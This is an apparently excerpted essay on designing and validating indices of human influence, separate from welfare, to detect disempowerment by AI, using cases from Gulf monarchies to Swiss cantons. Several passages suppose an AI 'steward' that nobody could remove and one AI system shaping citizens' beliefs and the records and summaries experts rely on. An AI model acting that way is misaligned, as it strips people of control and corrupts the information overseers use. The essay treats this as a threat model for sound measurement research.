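Political scientists have argued for decades about method variance in their data, because most measures of democracy and government rely on someone's judgement. In 1993 the sociologist Kenneth Bollen applied factor models to the problem, trying to separate the part of each rating that reflects democracy from the part that reflects the rater. According to *Democracy and Dichotomies* (Collier and Adcock, 1999), he used latent variables to combine eight scales, each with two to seven categories, into one scale from 0 to 100.

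How much a halo effect can distort ratings depends on how an organisation collects them. Møller and Skaaning (2021), in *Varieties of Measurement*, report that 42 of the 60 items in EIU's democracy index came from expert judgement, 14 from opinion surveys and four from public statistics. One country expert assessed the criteria before EIU's own team adjusted the scores, so a single person's impression of a country could affect most of its items. EIU did not publish the scores for individual items, so outsiders could not check the correlations between them. V-Dem instead asks several experts about each country and assesses how much they agree, how they respond to vignettes and how certain they are.

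Møller and Skaaning find that democracy ratings mostly correlate highly with one another, but that some correlations are strikingly low. They conclude that the ratings are not interchangeable. Even high agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks, because experts who read the same newspapers and reports may share the same errors.

Researchers at the World Bank compile the Worldwide Governance Indicators from surveys and expert assessments. In 2007 the political scientist Marcus Kurtz and the sociologist Andrew Schrank argued that such measures are biased because raters think better of governments whose economies are doing well. They also objected that the measures draw too heavily on business people and mix the quality of government with the economic policies those people prefer. Daniel Kaufmann, Aart Kraay and Massimo Mastruzzi, who produced the indicators, replied that the evidence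 did not support these criticisms.

In the terms of the matrix, Kurtz and Schrank argued that ratings of government overlap too much with ratings of prosperity. Agreement among the indicators' many sources does not by itself refute them, because a firm's managers and a risk analyst in London may both be impressed by the same boom. It is more useful to compare the ratings with a source that does not rely on impressions, such as how long an office takes to answer a test application. Even then, a fast office is evidence about the state's capacity rather than human influence, so the dispute is a warning to designers of influence measures, but the indicators cannot replace such measures.

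A similar dispute in 2024 was about change over time. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that expert ratings show a recent worldwide decline in democracy, but objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, show little sign of one. They suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic. Carl Henrik Knutsen and other researchers connected with V-Dem answered that the objective indicators also involve judgement and leave out much of what makes a country democratic. They also found the case for growing bias among experts weak.

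Campbell and Fiske anticipated disagreements like this. When two methods fail to converge, they say, one or both may be faulty, or what they are meant to measure may be more than one thing. The last explanation would apply here if incumbents lose elections as often as before while the press becomes less free, in which case both sides are measuring something real.

Experts on AI and society could drift in the same way. A constant bias matters little in a series over time because it cancels out when years are compared, but a growing bias toward lower ratings looks like disempowerment. Suppose experts' average rating of influence in a country falls from 0.60 to 0.50 over five years in which they have read a great deal about AI. The designer can ask them to rate again a fixed description of how the country worked at the start. If that rating has fallen from 0.60 to 0.54, about 0.06 of the 0.10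 drop comes from changes in the raters and 0.04 from changes in the country.

Existing indices that cover AI can be closely tied to income. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (Shin, 2026) combines the parts of an International Monetary Fund AI preparedness index that cover digital infrastructure, innovation and regulation. Across 143 countries, the rank correlation between this combined factor and a country's income group is 0.849, and the factor's average rises from 0.095 in low-income countries to 0.454 in high-income ones. Scores still vary within each income group, where a country near the top scores between 2.4 and 3.2 times as high as one near the bottom. The link with income is not a problem for Shin, who is measuring productive capacity. It would be a problem to treat the part on regulation and ethics as a sign that people control AI, because a steward that nobody could remove might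 have superb infrastructure and exemplary regulations.

These indices also do not agree especially well with one another. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026) reports average correlations of only 33 to 47 per cent between the major rankings of AI readiness and governance. Two rankings that each followed income as closely as Shin's factor, and had nothing else in common, would have a correlation of about 72 per cent. Some of the rankings must therefore depend on income much less, or combine it with very different things. A designer who picks one ranking cannot assume that another would give the same result.

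### Why the correlation should not be zero

A good index of influence can still correlate with welfare. If having a say makes people better off, the two should correlate in any accurate data. *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, a 2019 paper by Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors, argues for such an effect. It finds that countries that become democratic end up richer than they would otherwise have been, after allowing for the economic downturns that often come just before the change. More investment, schooling and health care seem to account for much of the gain. This contradicts what Przeworski and his colleagues found about investment, but both results are evidence about elections rather than popular control.

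Welfare could also increase influence, since people with schooling and spare time find it easier to organise, or a third factor such as peace could raise both. Correlations do not distinguish these possibilities. But a designer can state beforehand roughly how large a correlation she expects and why, and treat a much higher one as a sign of contamination.

Forcing the correlation to zero would distort the influence scores. A common way to do this is to predict influence from income and keep only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Suppose that two countries both score 0.75 for influence, and that the prediction from income is 0.70 for the rich one and 0.40 for the poor one. The adjusted scores are 0.05 and 0.35, so the poor country appears to have seven times as much influence as the rich one. If influence helped to make the rich country rich, the adjustment lowers its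 score because its influence raised its income.

Some overlap between influence and welfare scores comes from how they are defined, and statistics cannot remove it. *A Short History of Contestation and Participation* (Boese and Wilson, 2022) traces how researchers struggled to measure the two dimensions into which Robert Dahl divided democracy: contestation, which is competition for power, and participation, which is how many people may take part. Dahl acknowledged that the right to vote in free and fair elections belongs to both. Political parties could count under either. Later researchers kept using his two ideas with data that nobody had designed to measure them, and their results are hard to interpret. Money poses the same problem for influence and welfare because it buys both. An item included in both scores would make them correlate even if influence and welfare were unrelated, so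 a designer should settle which score each item belongs to before computing any correlations.

She should correlate changes as well as levels. The question about AI is whether influence falls within a country over time, and comparing Denmark with Chad is a poor guide to that. However, changes are much noisier than levels. If an index has a reliability of 0.8 in each of two years and its scores in those years correlate at 0.7, the reliability of the change between them is only (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7), or 0.33. Random error would then make almost any two changes look unrelated, so this test needs either long intervals or very precise measures.

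### When the two have always moved together

Even a matrix that meets all four criteria describes only the countries and years in its data. For example, if an indicator is an equal mixture of influence and welfare, each on the same standard scale, its correlation with influence depends entirely on how strongly influence and welfare are correlated in those data.

| Correlation between influence and welfare | Correlation between the mixed indicator and influence |
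|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |

In a world like the first row, hardly any test could distinguish the mixture from a perfect measure of influence. The mixture would make the same predictions, rank countries in almost the same order and agree with every other method. If AI then raised welfare in the places where it reduced influence, the world would move down the table. The same formula would then measure influence poorly, and the 0.97 from the old validation study would no longer apply.

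A larger sample does not help, because there is no country run by an unremovable steward to add. Factor models have the same limitation, since they estimate how strongly each score reflects influence under present conditions but cannot show that it will continue to do so. An expert who has always inferred influence partly from prosperity, and has usually been right, has had no occasion to learn that the inference can fail.

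The methods may also lose their independence. In 2026 a government's records, its citizens' survey answers and an outside expert's opinion are at least partly independent of one another. If one AI system came to compile the records, shape what citizens believe about their government and summarise the country for the expert, all three would depend on it. They would then agree more closely, and the index would look better by Campbell and Fiske's first criterion. The designer therefore has to check every few years where each method gets its information. She also needs cases in which influence and welfare have already diverged, because they are the only present evidence of how her index behaves when that happens.

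## Testing a measure on groups known to differ in influence

Influence and welfare already diverge in a few places, such as rich countries whose citizens cannot vote out the government. A designer can use these places in a known-group comparison, which tests a measure on groups already known, on other grounds, to differ on the construct. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a questionnaire on attitudes to the church, which its makers tested on churchgoers and on people who stayed away. Some people go to church out of habit rather than because they think well of it, but if both groups had scored the same, there would have been good reason to doubt the questionnaire.

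### Setting up the comparison

The designer starts with groups that differ in influence, and the evidence that they differ must not come from the measure she is testing. If her index includes expert ratings of democracy, she cannot also use those ratings to pick the groups, because the test would be circular. A constitutional fact works better, such as whether voters can remove the head of government, as long as she also checks that it holds in practice.

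Next, the researcher matches the groups on welfare, for instance on income, life expectancy and schooling, and writes down the gap she expects in their influence scores. If her index runs from 0 to 1, she might predict that the groups with more influence will score at least 0.30 higher, and that the groups' scores on a separate welfare measure will differ by no more than 0.05. Writing this down beforehand stops her from deciding later that she had expected a gap of only 0.08.

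The final check needs a welfare measure that wasn't used for matching. If a researcher matches countries on income, life expectancy and schooling, the HDI will show almost no gap between them, because it combines the same three things. Life satisfaction or infant mortality would be a real check.

She also needs more than a statistically insignificant difference in welfare. If the gap is 0.04 with a margin of error of 0.15, the true gap could be anything from −0.11 to 0.19, so the result does not show that the groups are equally well off. Margins this wide will be common with a small number of countries.

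### Rich monarchies and rich democracies

The Gulf monarchies are the obvious first test. UNDP places Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in its top category, "very high human development", with the United States and western Europe. V-Dem classes all three as closed autocracies, its term for regimes without multiparty elections for the chief executive or the legislature. In Saudi Arabia, the king appoints the ministers and the members of the national consultative council. The United States scored 0.74 on V-Dem's electoral index for 2025. An influence index that scored Saudi Arabia close to the United States would fail the test.

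UNDP's category is too broad for matching, and the HDI score can also mislead because its formula caps income at $75,000 per head. A very rich oil state with middling schooling can score the same as a much poorer democracy where people stay in school longer. A designer should therefore match countries on each component of the index separately.

Rentier state theory, which Kulveit and colleagues take from Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani's work in the 1980s, offers an explanation of why these countries are rich but give their citizens little say. A rentier state lives on oil or other outside income and hardly taxes its citizens, so they have less reason to get involved in politics, and the state can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues see this as a precedent for a state that gets its revenue from AI companies' profits instead of people's wages.

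Some political scientists doubt that oil has this effect. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in 2011 that the evidence came mostly from comparing different countries at the same time, and that growing reliance on oil does not push individual countries towards autocracy over many decades. The Gulf's ruling families mostly held power before anyone found oil there. Defenders of the theory replied that the effect appears only from the 1970s, when governments took control of oil revenue from foreign companies.

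This dispute over why people in oil states have little influence does not affect a known-group comparison, which requires only that they have little. It matters a great deal, however, to anyone who uses oil states to forecast how AI revenue will affect governments.

The Gulf monarchies have much in common besides their lack of elections, so an index that only detected oil exports would also separate them from Denmark. To guard against this, the designer can add Norway, which has oil and free elections and should score about the same as Denmark. She can also add Singapore, which is rich without oil and scored 0.43 on V-Dem's electoral index, and predict that it will fall between Saudi Arabia and the United States.

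There are also very few cases. If she pairs each of the six Gulf monarchies with a democracy, and her index has nothing to do with influence, there is a 1 in 64 chance that all six pairs come out in the predicted direction. But the six are neighbours with similar histories and institutions, so they give less evidence than six unrelated countries would.

Foreigners make up the large majority of residents in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Many are labourers who earn far less than citizens and whose right to stay depends on their job. A national average hides these differences, so the designer should match and score citizens separately. Foreign labourers have both less influence and less welfare than citizens, so comparing the two groups would not show whether a measure tracks influence or welfare.

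Changes within a single country avoid many of these difficulties. Kuwait's parliament was the most assertive in the Gulf, and its members could question ministers and vote them out. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The decree did not close hospitals or cut incomes, so an index of influence should fall sharply between 2023 and 2025, while a measure of welfare should barely move.

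Qatar is a harder test. Its citizens elected two thirds of their advisory council in 2021, but in a high-turnout referendum in November 2024 they approved a return to a council appointed by the emir. An index that counts votes cast would have shown high participation that year, even though the voters were giving up their only national elections.

### A vote in place of a meeting

Countries differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to show the effect of influence alone. That requires changing people's influence at random without changing anything else, as Olken (2010) did in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*. The study covered 49 villages in three parts of rural Indonesia that were about to apply for small projects, such as roads and irrigation, under a national programme. Each village proposed two projects, one from the whole village and one from its women.

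In 32 of the villages, representatives chose the projects at meetings, as the programme normally requires. The villages had an average population of 2,200, and about 48 people attended a typical meeting, most of them officials, neighbourhood heads or delegates of village groups. In the other 17 villages, every adult could vote, using ballots with a picture of each project. An average of 807 people per village voted, or 79 per cent of those eligible. All the villages drew up their lists of options in the same way, at small meetings in each hamlet.

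The vote did not change the type of project that the village as a whole proposed. With the vote, the women's projects went to poorer hamlets more often, and there was weak evidence that they also moved closer to the types that village leaders preferred. Olken suspects that leaders had more influence over which ideas got onto the list in poor hamlets, and the experiment did not change how that list was drawn up.

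People's opinions changed far more than the projects did.

| What villagers said in the survey | Increase where people voted (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The project accords with their wishes | 21 |
| The project will benefit them personally | 18 |
| They will use the project | 10 |
| They are satisfied with the programme | 13 |
| They would contribute labour, money or food | 17 |

The interviewers asked these questions before anything was built, so the villagers can't have been reacting to a finished project such as a better road. A forum of representatives from several villages decided later which proposals to fund, and it chose 12 of the 49 general projects and 11 of the 49 women's projects.

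Olken also checked whether people were more satisfied simply because the vote had picked projects they liked more. Most of the effect remained after he controlled for the type of project, whether it was in the respondent's own hamlet, and whether it had been the respondent's favourite. Only women had taken part in choosing the women's projects, and only women became more satisfied with them. Approval of the village head and the president did not change, so the vote had not just put people in a good mood about government.

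Satisfaction with the programme was higher in the villages where more people had a say, so a satisfaction question would pass a known-group comparison here and could be mistaken for a measure of influence. It would pass only because having a say made people more satisfied. If a steward governed them well, people could be just as satisfied without having a say.

Olken's data hint that a question about fairness may stop working in richer villages. In a poor village, at the 10th percentile of household spending in his sample, the vote raised ratings of the proposal's fairness by about 12 percentage points. In a village at the 90th percentile, the effect was about zero, although adults there had gained the same vote. The effect was smaller in richer villages for all nine survey measures he tried, and this difference was statistically significant for four. The richer village was only relatively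 well off, since the poorer one spent only about 40 per cent less per head, and the survey covered just five households per village. Still, the pattern is worrying for anyone who plans to measure influence in a prosperous society by asking how fair things seem.

One of Olken's less prominent findings may be more useful. People in the villages that voted were 34 percentage points more likely to say that somebody had tried to win their support for a particular project or representative. Others try to persuade a person when her choice can affect the result, which has little to do with how well she lives. Governments without real elections also run campaigns, so researchers would have to ask whether competing sides tried to persuade her on a decision that was still open.

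An influence index should probably show only a modest gap between the two kinds of village. The vote covered one of three stages, because hamlet meetings still drew up the list and the forum still allocated the money, and it concerned one pair of proposals in one year. One village head had already found a way around it. He had planned to use his influence at the meeting to get a project for one hamlet, but instead he persuaded another hamlet to vote for it by promising to lobby for a road there later. An index that rose from 0.2 to 0.8 because of this vote would be too sensitive to whether a vote is held.

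### Swiss citizens and their foreign neighbours

Switzerland offers a comparison with smaller differences in living standards and a longer history. Its 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a public vote, either on their own proposal (an initiative) or on a law or spending plan (a referendum). Frey and Stutzer (2000), in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, rated each canton's rules on a scale from 1 to 6. Basel-Landschaft scored highest, at 5.69, and Geneva lowest, at 1.75. They combined these ratings with a 1992 survey that asked more than 6,000 residents how satisfied they were with their lives, from 1 to 10.

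After allowing for age, income, employment and other personal characteristics, they found that an extra point on the scale went with a rise of 2.8 percentage points in the share of people who were completely satisfied. Moving from the lowest income group to the next one up went with a rise of about the same size.

Frey and Stutzer also compared citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same cantonal government and use the same schools and roads but generally cannot vote. If direct democracy made people happier only by producing better decisions, foreigners would benefit as much as citizens. The rise was 3.4 points for the Swiss and 1.0 for foreigners. They conclude that about two thirds of the gain for citizens comes from being able to take part and the rest from better results.

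The difference between the two groups is less certain than these figures suggest. When Frey and Stutzer tested it directly, in a single model covering everyone, the t-value (a measure of how far a result stands out from chance) was 1.70, below the 1.81 they required for even weak significance. Foreigners also differ from citizens in ways other than the vote, since they have moved country and were less satisfied overall.

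Later studies also cast doubt on the main result. Dorn, Fischer and colleagues (2005), in *Is It Culture or Democracy?*, used newer data from the Swiss Household Panel and found no robust link between direct democracy and happiness. Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, report no robust link after controlling for language. This objection is plausible because the cantons with the strongest popular rights are mainly German-speaking, and people in different language regions may answer questions about happiness differently. But Frey and Stutzer had also controlled for language and still found a link.

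Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, criticise both teams' statistics. Everyone in a canton lives under the same rules, so 6,000 interviews still provide only 26 cases for comparing strong and weak popular rights. They argue that neither team properly accounted for this, which tends to exaggerate the effect of institutions. Using a 2006 survey and a method designed for people grouped in regions, they found that popular rights had no substantial effect on happiness, but they found some evidence that people are more satisfied with democracy where citizens actually hold more votes.

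Stadelmann-Steffen later told Swissinfo that the effect on happiness disappears when the analysis includes satisfaction with democracy. That alone would not refute Frey and Stutzer, because if direct democracy made people happier by improving their opinion of their government, controlling for that opinion would hide a real effect. The stronger evidence against them is that she and Vatter found very little sign of a robust relationship between satisfaction with democracy and happiness.

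I think the sceptics have the stronger case, which helps anyone designing a measure of influence. If people are about equally satisfied wherever they live in Switzerland, the cantons are already matched on one measure of welfare while differing in what citizens can force to a vote. Comparing citizens with foreigners in the same canton gives an even sharper test. An index of influence over cantonal decisions should show a clear gap between the two groups in every canton, whether or not they differ in happiness.

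It is hard to decide which cantons have more influence. Geneva had the weakest rights on Frey and Stutzer's scale, but Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter report that Geneva, Zurich and Basel-Stadt held the most votes on initiatives between 1990 and 2005, although the rules were more favourable elsewhere, including in Basel-Landschaft. Large cities may have more organised groups that can collect signatures, or more to argue about. An index of the influence available to people would therefore rank Basel-Landschaft above Geneva, while an index of the influence they use might rank Geneva higher. A designer can't run the test until she has decided which kind of influence to measure, because she needs to know which canton ought to score higher.

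### Control over small things

A laboratory experiment can match welfare more exactly than a comparison of any two countries, because the experimenter sets the payoffs. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz gave one player the right to make a decision that affected both players' earnings. That player could keep the right or hand it to the other. The researchers found the least favorable terms on which each player would give up the right. They later offered each of these players two gambles that had the same chances and payoffs as keeping the right and handing it over, but involved no decision.

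A player who cared only about money would have valued the two gambles equally. On average, players valued the gamble that matched handing the right over more highly than the one that matched keeping it, so they had been willing to give up money to stay in charge.

So people can want influence for its own sake. This helps explain why Olken's villagers were satisfied, and it supports measuring influence separately. But the experiment measures how much a decision right is worth to the person who holds it, not how much the right lets her change. A player who would give the right away for nothing loses as much control without it as one who would pay a lot to keep it. Designers should not use willingness to pay as an indicator of influence, because it would fall as people got used to having less influence.

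The best-known study of control and well-being took place in an American nursing home. In 1976 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin had the residents of one floor hear a talk about how much they could decide for themselves. These residents could choose a plant to look after and which evening to see a film. On another floor the talk stressed that the staff were there to take care of everything, and nurses watered the plants. Within weeks the residents with more control seemed happier and more active. A follow-up eighteen months later reported that fewer of them had died.

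The difference in deaths made the study famous, but it is the weakest finding. Rodin and Langer published a correction in 1978 because they had miscalculated the statistic, and the difference was only marginally significant. The researchers also assigned whole floors rather than individuals, so any other difference between the two floors, such as the nurses, could have caused the results. The residents with more control also got an encouraging talk and a plant to care for, and nobody can say which of these mattered.

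If the effect is real, it complicates the last step of a known-group comparison. People who gain control may become healthier, so the welfare measure will show a gap even if the groups were perfectly matched. The designer can deal with this by measuring welfare before influence has had time to affect it, or by using a welfare measure that responds slowly, such as household wealth. The nursing home also shows that very little influence may be enough to make people feel better. The residents could choose which day to see a film, but the management decided everything else about the home and could have withdrawn the choice at any time.

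### The same decision from a person and from an AI

Experiments on AI can hold the decision constant, as Starke and Lünich did by showing everyone the same EU budget. But their participants only read about the budget, and none gained or lost influence. Such a study can test how people feel about decisions by AI, though not whether an index detects a loss of control.

A better design would separately vary who decides and whether people can overrule the decision. Suppose 800 people work in groups of five, and each group earns money that an outside person or an AI system then divides among its members. A person divides the money for half of the groups, and an AI system divides it for the other half. Within each half, half of the groups can cancel the division by majority vote. The researchers ask their questions before anyone votes, and they compare groups that received the same division. The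 scores below are invented.

| Who divides the money | Members can overrule | Members cannot overrule |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| An AI system | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A measure of influence should drop when members lose the power to overrule, but not when an AI system replaces the person they can overrule, since a majority has the same power in either case. This index correctly drops by 0.4 when members lose that power. It also drops by 0.2 when an AI system replaces the person, which must reflect what people think of AI. If the public grew more comfortable with AI over the next decade, the index would rise by up to 0.2 without anyone gaining any control.

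### Why none of these groups lives under a steward

The rulers in these cases are all people, or institutions that people run. A Gulf monarch depends on soldiers who could refuse an order, relatives who could replace him, and allies abroad whose opinion he has to consider. His subjects know whom to petition. An AI steward that nobody could remove might need none of these people, and an indicator of whether soldiers would obey has never been tested on a government without soldiers. Scoring Saudi Arabia correctly is a reason to trust such an indicator for populations with a little less influence, but how much less is a guess.

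Nearly everyone in these studies could regain their influence or leave. Kuwait's suspension had a time limit, Indonesian villages elect their heads, foreigners in Switzerland can apply for citizenship, and laboratory experiments end the same day. These cases therefore cannot test whether an index distinguishes a temporary loss of influence from a permanent one. They also cannot show what happens to an index after two generations of dependence, when nobody remembers doing the work themselves.

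The experiments also increased people's influence, whereas disempowerment reduces it. Olken, like Langer and Rodin, gave people more say than they were used to and found they became more satisfied. Slowly taking away the same amount of influence might not make them equally dissatisfied. People might hardly notice the loss, and a measure that responded well in the experiments would then fail to respond.

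Most of the country comparisons set places with competitive elections against places without them, so an index that detects only elections would pass nearly all of them. But an AI steward could leave elections in place and still decide everything. The designer therefore needs groups in which people vote but their votes have little influence. Olken describes one in Indonesian villages. Under President Soeharto, who ruled until 1998, villagers elected their village heads, but only from candidates approved by local officials, the army and the police. The winner had to help the ruling party win national elections. After Soeharto fell, this vetting ended and many villages held new elections.

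Indonesian villages held ballots both before and after 1998, but votes had more influence afterward. Incomes fell because the country was in a severe financial crisis. An index of influence should rise between 1997 and 2000, a measure of income should fall between 1997 and 1998, and an index that mixes the two could easily show little change. Few historical periods separate influence from welfare so cleanly, but a designer worried about AI would most like to see a case where welfare rose as influence fell.

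A failure in any of these comparisons is more informative than a success. If an index ranks Saudi Arabia level with Denmark, or fails to register the closing of Kuwait's parliament, the designer can discard it without a theory of what AI will do. If it gets every comparison right, she learns that it works when human rulers hold the power that citizens lack. To test it where there is no human ruler, she still has only the invented societies, the formulas and the drills.
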